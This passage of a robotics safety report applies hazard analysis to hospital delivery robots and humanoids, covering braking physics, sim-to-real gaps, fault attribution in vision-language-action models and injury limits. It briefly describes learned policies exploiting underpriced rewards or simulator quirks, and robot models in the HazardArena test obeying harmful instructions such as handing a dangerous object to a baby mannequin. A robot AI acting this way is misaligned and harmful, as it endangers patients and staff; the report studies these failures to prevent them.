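Treating developers as controllers is a good idea, because they chose the reward and can change it. For the delivery robot, an entry might read: "The developers provide a reward with no penalty for speed beside hidden areas, while training a policy for corridors with parked trolleys." The analysis of layers is less convincing. Its entries lack the context that Leveson and Thomas require, and its countermeasures, such as more varied training data, are standard advice for training any network. The evidence is also weak, because Qi and colleagues rate their own method as more comprehensive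 than STPA, though slower and more complex, without counting any extra hazards it found.

Another option, when the analyst cannot read the policy, is to test it. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They divided the flight into phases, wrote one unsafe control action of each type for avoiding obstacles, and then varied the conditions to see which of these actions occurred. With a single tree in the way, the drone succeeded in every run in calm air, in 95% of runs in a wind of 4.5 m/s, in 55% at 9 m/s and in 40% at 18 m/s. The failures at 9 m/s came mainly from swerving by the wrong amount.

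The most useful result is that in the calm runs, all 20 of which counted as successes, the drone came closer to the tree than the 25 cm its operating rules allowed. The success rate alone would not have revealed this. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 m/s. That is generous for a condition in which one run in 20 failed, and would be far too generous for a robot among patients. They also retrained the drone with stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close, but have not yet published the results.

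### Causes specific to learned policies

Trial-and-error training does not teach a policy to avoid a harm that carries no penalty, and too small a penalty can have the same effect. Suppose training deducted 1 point per second and 100 points per collision from the delivery robot's score (all figures are illustrative). Driving 2 m past a trolley takes 1.7 s at full speed and 4 s at 0.5 m/s, so the robot loses 2.3 more points by slowing down. If someone steps out from behind one trolley in 100, and only the fast robot hits them, slowing down saves an average of 1 point per trolley. Full speed therefore scores better. Slowing down scores better only if people step out from behind more than about one trolley in 43, or if the collision penalty is more than 233 points.

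Delayed harms count for even less, because training usually discounts later rewards and penalties. Senczyszyn and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step. At ten steps a second, a penalty that arrives 30 seconds after the choice keeps only 5% of its value. A robot trained this way would learn little from a choice that leads it to block a bed half a minute later.

The robot may also encounter situations that were missing from the policy's training. If everyone in the simulator walked upright, the policy was never trained on a patient crawling towards a dropped slipper, so the robot's response is hard to predict even if the detector locates the patient.

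Differences between the simulator and the real robot are a third cause. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) groups them into dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. According to *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026), policies can learn to exploit a simulator's quirks, for instance by taking shortcuts through spaces that a real robot could not enter. Simulators also often omit the limitations of real motors. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) lists friction, play in the gears, limited force and delays among these, and proposes making the real motors behave like the simulated ones instead of improving the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that most simulators ignore changes in floor friction from wear or moisture, and that small errors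 in friction can make a walking robot unstable.

If the delivery robot's simulator left out the 0.4 s delay before braking starts, the policy would learn to brake 0.72 m from a person. The real robot needs 1.2 m to stop, so it would hit them at almost 1 m/s. This is a planning fault, because the real brakes work as specified.

Finally, a policy can change after release. During training, many methods make the policy choose a random action now and then, to find out whether it works better. If engineers left this switched on in the hospital for 1% of choices, a robot choosing ten times a second would do something random about every ten seconds. Planned changes need analysis too. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, sort them by how much engineers can establish in advance:

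- The change does not affect safety.
- The system picks from options that are safe in all conditions.
- The system picks from options that are safe only in certain conditions.
- The system works out new options while it is running.

A delivery robot that switched between braking settings for dry and wet floors would belong to the third group. The analyst would have to consider what happens if the robot notices the wet floor too late. Diemert and Weber found 8 unsafe control actions in a water heater, 29 in a wireless sensor network and 45 in an underwater vehicle. They did not test whether ordinary STPA would have found them too.

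Each of these causes leaves different traces.

| Cause | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| The reward omits or underprices a harm | The trolley or person is in the policy's input; the policy makes the same choice every time; the run scores well under the training reward |
| Training did not include the situation | The input resembles nothing in the training records; failures cluster in one condition |
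| The simulator differs from the robot | The policy makes the same choice in the simulator, but the real robot moves differently |
| The policy explores or has changed | The released version makes a different choice from the same input; the version number may have changed |

For the trolley row, the team can replay the recorded approach in the simulator at both speeds and compare the scores. If full speed scores higher, retraining with the same reward will probably produce the same behaviour.

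### Control faults

The next table covers faults that occur after the policy has made a safe choice. All figures are illustrative.

| Control fault | Example | Effect | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The stop command reaches the brakes 0.2 s late | The robot travels 24 cm further | A gap between the command and the first drop in speed |
| Saturation | Someone has put 30 kg of infusion bags on top, and the brakes are already at full force | It needs 1.42 m to stop instead of 1.2 m | A brake command at its maximum while the speed falls too slowly |
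| Slipping wheels | The floor is freshly mopped | It needs 1.92 m to stop | Wheels at a standstill while the laser scan keeps changing |
| Lost balance | New, stronger brakes tip the cabinet forwards | It falls on the person it was stopping for | Wheels at a standstill while the camera images tilt |
| Excess force | A nurse's foot is trapped below the bumper, and the motor controller adds power to reach the chosen speed | The robot crushes the foot | Motor current rising while the wheels stand still |

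Slipping can also cause a perception fault. If the wheels lock, their speed sensors read zero, and a robot that relies on them will calculate that it is stationary even as it slides towards the nurses' station.

Stronger brakes are not always safer, because they can make a cabinet lose its balance. A cabinet tips forwards when its deceleration exceeds g·b/h, where g is gravity, h is the height of its centre of mass and b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels. If h is 0.7 m and b is 0.2 m, the limit is 2.8 m/s². Braking at 3 m/s² would shorten the calculated stopping distance from 1.2 m to 0.72 m, but the cabinet would fall over.

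### When stopping is dangerous

A wheeled robot that brakes gently stops and stays still without power. Stopping in a lift doorway can still be the wrong choice, but the robot is stable. A walking robot, however, falls over if its motors lose power.

Established machine safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe, but a humanoid needs power, working sensors and a working balance policy to stay in its safe state, standing still on both feet. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

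The team, all at Siemens, built a work cell around a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid. The robot carries a small cube between two stations in a 3 m by 1.5 m area. A light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone crossing, guards the open side. When someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a wireless message to the robot, and the robot's balance policy brings it to a standstill.

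| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects someone | 11 ms |
| The safety controller reads the signal | 4–10 ms |
| The safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| The wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, with an upper limit of 192 ms |
| The robot processes the message | 5–20 ms |
| The robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 s. That matches the sum only if the wireless message takes its usual 39 ms. If the message takes 192 ms, its limit, the total is nearly 1.3 s. The difference affects where the light curtain has to go, because the relevant standard uses an approach speed of 1.6 m/s for people. At that speed, a person covers 1.8 m in 1.1 s and about 2 m in 1.3 s. Both distances exceed the shorter side of the cell, even without an allowance for the robot's own movement.

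The most uncertain figure is how long the robot takes to stop. A robot with both feet on the ground can stop quickly. If the command arrives mid-step, the robot usually has to put its foot down first, and stopping too abruptly may make it fall. In the unsafe control action table, too abrupt a "stop" is therefore unsafe while the robot is on one foot.

In 12 trials, the team cut the communication link in four ways, and the robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. This is encouraging, but 12 trials without a fall are statistically compatible with a fall rate of up to 22%. The full results on stopping distance are still to come.

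Ding and colleagues do not claim that the whole system meets a certified safety level. In a conventional Siemens emergency stop, two switches cut the power, with an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid's balance policy replaces these switches, and nobody has established its failure rate or how it behaves when something goes wrong. Until these are known, Ding and colleagues suggest limiting the robot's walking speed and how often it has to make such stops, and providing physical protection against falls.

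Another approach is to predict at each moment whether the robot could still stop safely, and to stop it before that becomes impossible. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this for the same model of robot. Three of the Siemens researchers also worked on this study. A state counts as safe if a fixed stopping policy can bring the robot to a stable stance without a fall, a collision or an overextended joint. To label a state, the team replayed it in a simulator, triggered the stop and recorded the result. They sampled states most densely where the network had been making mistakes.

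On five new runs by the real robot, the network missed 5.9% of the unsafe states and raised false alarms for 30.0% of the safe ones. The labels for these runs also came from simulated stops, so the test shows how well the network predicts the simulator's results from real starting points. In the simulation experiments, most unsafe cases were upper-body collisions during the stop rather than falls.

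Increasing the floor's friction in simulation also cut the share of unsafe states the network recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%. Sun and colleagues explain that a hard stop tips the robot over when its feet grip too well. A hospital that replaced smooth vinyl with a grippier surface to prevent patient falls might therefore make this robot more likely to fall.

Engineers can make the network more cautious. In one simulation test, the most cautious setting recognised 99.4% of unsafe states but only 62% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that an accuracy above 99% satisfies the requirements of SIL 2, the second of four levels for grading safety functions. That claim goes too far, because the figure comes from simulation and measures only the prediction, while a safety level has to cover the whole stop, including the policy that keeps the robot upright. Five months later, Ding and colleagues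 wrote that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not provide the failure rate that certification needs.

### STPA compared with failure mode analysis

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, while taking much less time and money. Leveson devised STPA, so outside evidence is important. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people using STPA were on average 12% more effective than people using FMEA, but they took 22 minutes longer. This supports the claim that STPA finds more causes but contradicts the claim that it takes less time.

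There are good reasons to expect STPA to work better than FMEA for a learned policy. STPA looks for unsafe interactions between parts that work correctly, as Stefanakos and colleagues point out, and a policy that does exactly what its reward encouraged is such a part. FMEA handles these interactions badly, according to *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025). An FMEA of the policy might list "chooses too high a speed", but 1.2 m/s is fine in an empty corridor and dangerous beside a trolley. STPA makes the analyst write down the context in which the speed is dangerous.

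However, the table's use case and step columns already supply much of that context, so the advantage is probably smaller here than in general comparisons. FMEA also includes severity and likelihood ratings, which help a team decide what to fix first. STPA can produce up to a few thousand requirements for a complex system, and *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) notes the lack of frameworks for ranking them.

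It makes sense to use both methods for the delivery robot. STPA is worth the extra time for the policy's three commands, which can be dangerous in some situations even when nothing has broken. FMEA is quicker for the motor controller, brakes and wheels, whose intended behavior is specified. The team should still trace each stop command through to the robot's motion on the floor, because listing commands or parts won't show that a robot sliding on locked wheels can register a speed of zero.

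## Robots in which one network turns images into motion

The delivery robot described so far has a person detector that passes a list of people to a navigation policy. Many newer robots instead use a single network to turn images into motion, so they have no such list.

### From images and an instruction to motion

An end-to-end policy is a single network that turns camera images into robot motion. If it also takes an instruction in ordinary language, it is a vision-language-action model. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual parts. A vision encoder turns each camera image into numbers. A larger network, typically pretrained on images and text from the internet, combines these numbers with the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. A final part produces the movements, often as a short sequence called a chunk. Developers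 then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, such as recordings of people steering the robot by remote control.

Some of these models are already in use in warehouses. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reports the company's claim that its model halved the number of times people had to step in because of the robot. There is less evidence about using such models in hospital corridors. Google DeepMind (2026) says in its model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device that it tested the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and that the risks of mobile platforms are out of scope.

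Suppose the delivery robot's manufacturer replaces the detector and the policy with one network. The network takes the camera images, the laser scan and an instruction such as "Take these medicines to ward 3", and outputs speeds and directions for the next half-second (all figures for this robot are illustrative). The motor controller, bumper and stop button stay the same.

Acting in chunks creates a new hazard by itself. If the robot finishes each chunk before it uses new images, it can travel 60 cm at full speed before it responds to a person. It then needs its usual 1.2 m to stop, so it would hit someone who steps out 1.5 m ahead, however good its vision is. Gao and colleagues point out that designers have to decide when new observations should replace an earlier sequence of actions.

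### Why the three types of fault blur

To sort a fault in a modular robot, the analyst asks first whether the robot's belief was accurate enough, and then whether the action would have been safe if the belief had been true. The analyst can't answer either question for the new network, because it has no output listing people that could be compared with who was in the corridor. The three parts of Xu and colleagues' network look like perception, planning and control, but they exchange long arrays of numbers whose meaning no engineer specified.

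The third question, whether the body did what the robot had chosen, can still be answered for the delivery robot because the network passes a speed and a direction to an ordinary motor controller. It is harder to answer for a robot arm. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* describes grippers that missed a sponge by less than a centimetre. As with the missed cup, any of the three types of fault could be responsible, but this network has no separate outputs to tell them apart.

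Some designers are restoring the boundaries between components. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) omits the learned action model and has a general vision-language model call separate skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. An analyst can use a log of those calls to tell whether the model chose the wrong skill or a skill failed. For a robot without such boundaries, the analyst has four options.

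### Writing rows on behaviour alone

The simplest option is to describe what the robot does without specifying the type of fault. The trolley row keeps its step, deviation, effect and harm, and its cause becomes "the network does not slow down for a half-hidden person". The row stays valid when the manufacturer retrains the network, and it includes only what the team can observe.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) labels recorded robot failures as "task planning", "action execution" or "indeterminate". Under its rules, these labels describe behaviour and do not establish internal causes. For example, closing a cabinet before putting the object inside counts as a planning failure, even if the robot closes the door perfectly.

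These labels are easy to mistake for fault types. A delivery robot that heads for the right ward and hits someone on the way would probably count as an execution failure, although the cause may be that it did not detect the person. A larger drawback is that a purely behavioural row gives developers little guidance on what to repair. A speed cap beside trolleys works whatever the cause, but developers cannot tell from the row whether to collect more images of half-hidden people or more demonstrations of slowing down.

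### Reading beliefs out of the network

Researchers can also study what the network represents about the scene by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts some fact about the scene from the network's internal activity. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) did this with MolmoBot, which controls a robot arm. In simulation, one probe predicted whether the gripper was touching the target with 91.3% accuracy.

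A probe can read information accurately from a network without showing how the network uses it. When the researchers altered the activity that encoded the wrist's angle, the robot turned its wrist the opposite way, as though correcting an error, so that activity worked like a belief about the angle. Altering the activity associated with the gripper changed the command directly. Probe accuracy could not distinguish the two cases. A probe for "person ahead" in the delivery robot might therefore be detecting the network's preparation to brake. If so, the probe's lack of response beside the trolley would only confirm that the robot did not brake.

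Two papers describe ways to test what a robot's actions depend on. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) removes the activity a probe relies on and tests whether the robot's actions change. *VLA-Trace* (2026) blocks the connections from the image or the instruction to the part of the network that produces the action. Both methods require access to the inside of the network, which a hospital is unlikely to have.

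Asking a model what it sees is easier, but its answer may have little to do with how it moves. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general vision-language models on 1,931 routes for each type of user, including a drone and a four-legged robot. It compared whether a model named the obstacle correctly with whether its predicted motion reached the goal without a collision.

| Model | Named correctly, succeeded | Named correctly, failed | Named wrongly, succeeded | Named wrongly, failed |
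|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% | 16.4% | 33.2% | 21.4% |
| Idefics3-8B | 14.9% | 10.4% | 40.4% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8% | 23.3% | 8.5% | 63.4% |

Hu and colleagues warn that their four groups do not separate causes, although one caption calls the second column "pure planning failure". Their results support the warning. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 64% of the cases where it named the obstacle correctly and in 61% of those where it did not. The difference was at most 7 percentage points for all seven models, and one of them succeeded more often when it did not name the obstacle correctly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result in a simple grid world, where corrections to a model's stated beliefs rarely coincided with changes in its actions.

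Examining the network's internal activity can still reveal hazards that nobody had thought of. When the MolmoBot researchers froze the arm while it was reaching for an object, the network's activity shifted towards the pattern for grasping, and the share of commands to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points. Freezing the arm while it was putting an object down made the gripper open. A safety stop causes the same kind of pause, so a team whose robot has an arm should add a row to its hazard table for what the arm does when it restarts.

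### The substitution test on the trolley row

A third option is to change one thing and see whether the failure disappears. In a robot with modules, the analyst can replace a module's output. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, automated this for three simulated navigation agents with separate perception, memory, planning and decision functions. Their method corrects each error in turn, reruns the rest of the trip and attributes the failure to the earliest error whose correction makes the trip succeed. Correcting the function identified this way made 81% to 97% of the failed trips succeed. The method needs a source of correct answers, which here included the simulator's complete map.

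With a single network, the analyst has to change the situation instead. Suppose a dummy moves out from behind a linen trolley when the robot is 1.5 m away, and the robot hits it in 18 of 20 runs.

The team first dresses the dummy in a bright jacket to make it easier to see, keeping the path and timing the same. If the robot now stops, it probably had not detected the half-hidden figure before, which is a perception fault. But the network may have detected the figure and learned to slow down only for conspicuous people. It may also slow down for anything bright, which the team can check by hanging the jacket on the trolley without the dummy. If the robot still hits the dummy in the jacket, it either cannot detect a person in that spot or does not respond to one.

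Next, the team takes off the jacket and adds a sentence to the instruction: "A person is standing behind the linen trolley." If the robot slows down, it can act on the information when told, which again suggests a perception fault. The team should repeat the run with the same instruction but nobody behind the trolley, because the word "person" may make the robot slow down anywhere. A changed instruction can also trigger a different learned behaviour, as *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found for robot arms.

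If the added sentence makes no difference, the robot may have a planning fault, or the network may be ignoring the words. The second explanation is quite plausible. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), every model tested kept a high success rate on a standard set of tasks after the researchers removed the instruction. *LA4VLA* (2026) kept the instructions but swapped the images, and opposite instructions then no longer produced clearly different movements. The team should first check that "drive slowly" changes the robot's speed in an empty corridor. If it doesn't, they can't learn anything from the added sentence.

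Finally, the team replays the recorded speeds and directions through a reference controller on a robot with good brakes and a dry floor. Suppose the network ordered a stop as soon as the dummy appeared, but the original robot braked at only 0.6 m/s², needed 1.68 m to stop, and hit the dummy at about 0.5 m/s. The reference robot brakes at 1 m/s² and stops 30 cm short of the dummy, so the original robot had a control fault. If the reference robot also hits the dummy, the commands were unsafe, but the team cannot tell from the replay whether perception or planning was responsible. A replay also repeats any corrections the network made for faults in the first robot's body, and those corrections may be wrong for a robot without those faults.

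The results are more useful in combination.

| Bright jacket | Added sentence | Replay on reference robot | Most likely fault | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | Hits | Perception | The jacket and the sentence each make the robot cautious for another reason |
| Stops | Hits | Hits | Perception | The network has learned to stop only for conspicuous people |
| Hits | Hits | Hits | Planning | The network cannot recognise people beside trolleys and ignores the added sentence |
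| Hits | Hits | Stops | Control | The replayed commands include corrections for the faulty body |

Every cell needs repeated runs, because collision counts vary by chance. Even if a change had no effect, a difference at least as large as that between 18 collisions in 20 runs and 12 in 20 would turn up in about one in 15 such comparisons. The table should record the fault type as provisional and list the substitutions that support it.

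### Labelling recorded failures

The last option is to collect failures and label them. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested four models on a two-armed robot that wiped dishes, put a sponge in a pot, unzipped bags and folded shorts. Each combination of task, model and test condition had 50 trials. Annotators replayed the logs and videos and labelled each failure by its earliest causal error. *Failing Forward* (2026) also labelled failures by the earliest meaningful error. *APT* (2026) compared its own model with π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence, in 20 trials each on chains of tasks.

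| Study | Failures labelled | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* | 180, real and simulated | Grasping 32%; releasing or placing 18%; drifting off course 15%; not following the instruction 10%; perception 9%; timing 6%; language 6% |
| *Failing Forward* | 424 | Grasping the largest share; no action attempted 22.6% |
| *APT*, π0.5 | 20 in 20 trials | Wrong subtask or wrong moment to switch 12; wrong target 8 |
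| *APT*, its own model | 7 in 20 trials | Wrong subtask or wrong moment to switch 2; wrong target 4; physical execution 1 |

Perception probably causes more than the 9% of failures shown in the first row, because the list mixes symptoms with causes. The same study attributes grasping errors mainly to poor visual localisation and noisy depth readings, and it reports that many failures are hard to trace to a single root cause. The sample is also small compared with the roughly 1,750 failures on the real robot alone implied by the success rates on the four tasks. In the second row, "no action attempted" could mean that the robot did not find the object, did not understand the instruction or got stuck.

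The shares also change with the task. All of π0.5's failures in *APT* concerned language. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which used a different robot arm, π0.5 had the lowest rate of semantic failures of the models tested but a relatively high rate of execution failures. A hospital therefore can't copy shares from a published study into its own table.

Automatic labelling takes less work than labelling by hand. *HumanCLAW* (2026) applies a fixed list of rules to the logs, and the first matching rule sets the label. Anyone can reproduce the result, but a different order of rules could give a different cause. *Guardian* (2025) uses a vision-language model. The model caught 96% of execution failures in which the robot made no progress, but only 61% of those in which an object ended up in the wrong state or place. It confirmed successes more reliably (91–92%)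 than it flagged failures (76–85%). Such a model could sort thousands of recordings, but people should still label the ones in which somebody could have been hurt.

For most rows, the behavioural description is enough to choose a countermeasure. The substitution test is worth the effort when the harm is serious and the possible causes need different repairs. Probes can support the test's result but should not be used alone to identify the type of fault.

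### HazardArena

All four options start from something that visibly went wrong, but a robot can also hurt someone while skilfully doing exactly what it was told. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this, with 51 risky tasks in seven categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, electricity and personal injury.

Each dangerous task has safe versions that need nearly the same movement. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a stove in the dangerous version and on a tray in the safe one. If a robot fails at the dangerous version, it may have recognised the danger or may be unable to make the movement. Testing it on the safe version shows whether it can make the movement.

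Chen and colleagues also record how far the robot gets with each task. It "attempts" a task when its gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object. It "commits" when the gripper or the object reaches a position from which the harm is imminent, such as a fork at the opening of a socket, even if the robot then drops the fork. It "succeeds" when it completes the task.

They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 demonstrations of only safe tasks, then tested them on ten pairs, with 300 simulated runs per pair. These are the averages over the ten pairs.

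| Model | Completed safe task | Completed dangerous task | Committed to dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

The more capable models also completed more dangerous tasks, and each model completed more of both safe and dangerous tasks as it trained. On a real robot arm, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous objects, π0 completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of dangerous ones. It handed a dangerous object to a soft baby mannequin in 82 of 100 trials.

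The result is not very surprising, because the models had been given no examples of refusing and the dangerous instruction was an explicit request for the harmful act. HazardArena therefore measures whether a robot obeys a harmful order. In a hospital, the order will more often be harmless and the danger will come from the surroundings, where it may be harder to recognise.

Adding demonstrations of refusal to the training cut the real robot's completion rate on dangerous tasks to 0.4%, while its rate on safe tasks stayed at 47.4%. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in tasks whose safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike. The refusal demonstrations appear to cover the same kinds of task as the test, so the results provide little evidence of how the robot would handle unfamiliar dangers.

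Chen and colleagues also tried a separate vision-language model as a judge that could block the robot. The judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test but none of the hazards to property. Each decision took about three seconds, during which the delivery robot would travel 3.6 m. The judge could check an instruction before the robot sets off, but would be too slow to react to someone stepping out from behind a trolley.

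### A row for a danger the robot does not recognise

Suppose a nurse tells the new delivery robot, "Give the tablets to the person at the desk", and walks away. A six-year-old visitor is standing at the desk. The robot finds the desk, stops at a safe distance and unlocks the drawer, giving the child access to the tablets.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Hand over the medicines at the nurses' station |
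| Deviation | The robot unlocks the drawer for a child |
| Cause | Every handover in the demonstrations was to a member of staff, and none showed the robot refusing |
| Type of fault | Danger not recognised |
| Effect | The child takes the tablets |
| Harm | Poisoning |
| Countermeasure | Open the drawer only for a valid staff badge, whatever the instruction |

In a modular robot that had correctly identified the child, this would be a planning fault. It still needs its own entry because the usual remedies for planning faults, such as slower speeds and wider margins, would not prevent it. It is also easy to miss. The robot does not collide with anything or stop suddenly, and it logs the delivery as completed, so nobody reviewing failed trips would find it.

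The team can test this row with twin scenarios like HazardArena's, running the same handover with a nurse and with a child-sized dummy. The robot passes only if it opens the drawer for the nurse and keeps it locked for the dummy. The nurse trial is needed because a robot with a jammed drawer would also keep the tablets from the child.

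## Rating the harm and the risk of each row

Before rating a row that says "the robot hits the person", the analyst has to work out who is in the way, which part of the body the robot strikes, how fast it is moving at impact, and what happens to the person next. The delivery robot's cabinet is 1.2 m tall, so it would strike a standing adult on the shins, thighs or hips and a small child on the chest or face. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same missed detection bruises an adult but breaks a small child's bones.

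### Impact speed in the trolley row

Suppose the robot is driving at v = 1.2 m/s when a person steps out 1.0 m ahead (all figures are illustrative). It starts braking after 0.3 s, slightly sooner than in the earlier examples. It covers 0.36 m in that time, which leaves d = 0.64 m for braking. On a dry floor it decelerates at a = 1.0 m/s², so the impact speed is √(v² − 2ad) = √(1.44 − 2 × 1.0 × 0.64) = 0.4 m/s.

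| Situation | Distance left for braking | Impact speed | Robot's kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, braking at 1.0 m/s² | 0.64 m | 0.40 m/s | 8 J |
| Wet floor, braking at 0.6 m/s² | 0.64 m | 0.82 m/s | 34 J |
| Dry floor, detection 0.3 s later | 0.28 m | 0.94 m/s | 44 J |
| No braking | – | 1.20 m/s | 72 J |

The late detection multiplies the impact speed by 2.3 and, because energy rises with the square of speed, the impact energy by 5.5. If the person steps out 1.5 m ahead, the same late detection does no harm because the robot still stops in time. The row therefore needs to state the distance and the floor condition, or the team should rate the worst combination it considers realistic.

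At the capped speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot stops within 0.51 m even if the floor is wet and the detection is late.

### Contact limits for robots beside people

The best-known limits on contact between robots and people come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. ISO 10218-2:2025 incorporates most of the specification's requirements, according to its British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the contact limits moved unchanged into Annex M of the new standard. The annex is "informative", meaning it offers guidance and sets no requirements. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU listed the standard as harmonised on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow it can presume they meet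 the parts of EU machinery law it covers.

The limits rest mainly on a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly increased pressure on 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification doubles the permitted force, except on the head and face.

The specification converts a force limit into a speed limit by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has mass m_R, the struck part of the body has effective mass m_H, and the spring has the stiffness k of the tissue. At relative speed v, the peak force is v√(μk), where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H). For a leg, m_H is the whole body's 75 kg, because a standing person cannot pull the leg back. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the values for each body part.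 The table below applies them with the robot's full mass of 100 kg, since the whole cabinet moves.

| Body part | Force limit for a brief contact | Peak force at 0.40 m/s | At 0.82 m/s | At 0.94 m/s | Highest speed within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh or knee | 440 N | 590 N | 1,200 N | 1,370 N | 0.30 m/s |
| Lower leg | 260 N | 640 N | 1,310 N | 1,500 N | 0.16 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 220 N | 460 N | 530 N | 0.12 m/s |

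Even the mildest collision exceeds all three limits. To meet the lower-leg limit by slowing down alone, the robot would have to take over six minutes to travel a 60 m corridor that now takes it 50 seconds. A collision at the 0.5 m/s cap would still hurt, but the cap is worthwhile because it prevents many collisions.

The final draft of ISO 10218-2 included a simpler rule that treated any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe if the robot has a blunt shape, but *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out that heavy robots exceed the force limits even then. At 0.25 m/s, the delivery robot would press on a shin with about 400 N.

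A person trapped against a wall is in more danger because the body cannot move away, and the doubled limits no longer apply. Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification for still using the ordinary effective mass in this case. If the lower leg cannot move at all, the highest speed that stays within its limit falls from 0.08 m/s to 0.05 m/s.

None of these limits formally applies to a hospital delivery robot. ISO 10218-2 covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, assumes the people present are working adults, and leaves out healthcare and service robots that the public can reach. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016) says its principles can be useful for other robots. The standard for service robots is ISO 13482, but its second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft in June 2026. A hospital can use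 the contact limits as a reference, but a force that a healthy adult tolerates may not be safe for a frail patient.

### Fractures and falls

The limits mark where pain begins, so exceeding one may not cause an injury. Crash tests provide more direct evidence of injury risk. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobile robot into an adult dummy and a child dummy. The robot weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a dummy passenger, so the delivery robot's weight falls between the two.

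For the adult, they estimated the risk of a broken shin at 7.7% at 1.0 m/s, 14.9% at 1.5 m/s and 33.2% at 3.1 m/s. They estimated the risk to be 1.68 times as high for men over 70 and 1.89 times as high for women over 70. At 1.0 m/s, which is close to the delivery robot's impact speed after a late detection, the risk would be about 13% for these men and 15% for these women.

The fall after a blow can do more harm than the blow itself. The adult dummy fell in three trials, and in one of them its head hit the ground hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not. The same was true in 7 of the child dummy's 14 trials. Driving more slowly made little difference to these head injuries. For a hospital, the largest gap in the evidence is how likely a real person would be to fall. Tests with dummies could not show this, because people try to keep their balance and some are much better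 at it than others.

In the two-mass model, the robot and a 75 kg person are moving together at 57% of the impact speed when the tissue is most compressed. That is 0.23 m/s in the mildest collision and 0.54 m/s after a late detection, and either speed might topple someone using a walking frame. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations, a rubber cover cut the head's peak acceleration by up to 82%, but padding spreads the push over a longer time without removing it.

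Their results for children are harder to interpret. The simulations predicted concussion in small children from a blow to the head at only 0.15 m/s, while the crash tests produced very low head injury scores at 1.0 m/s. Until someone explains the difference, it makes sense to treat any contact with a child's head as potentially serious.

### Severity scales

Different scales can give the same injury different ratings. Paez-Granados and Billard use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which they count a broken shin as level 2, "moderate". ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, has four levels:

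- S0: nobody is hurt
- S1: injuries that are moderate at worst
- S2: serious injuries that may threaten life, though the person will probably live
- S3: injuries that kill, or that the person may well not survive

Read literally, the definition of S1 covers both a bruise and a broken shin, but Hawkins and colleagues call bruises "minor" and broken bones "major". A team can avoid confusion by writing an example beside each level. For the delivery robot, three levels are enough: minor (a bruise), serious (a broken bone or a head injury) and fatal.

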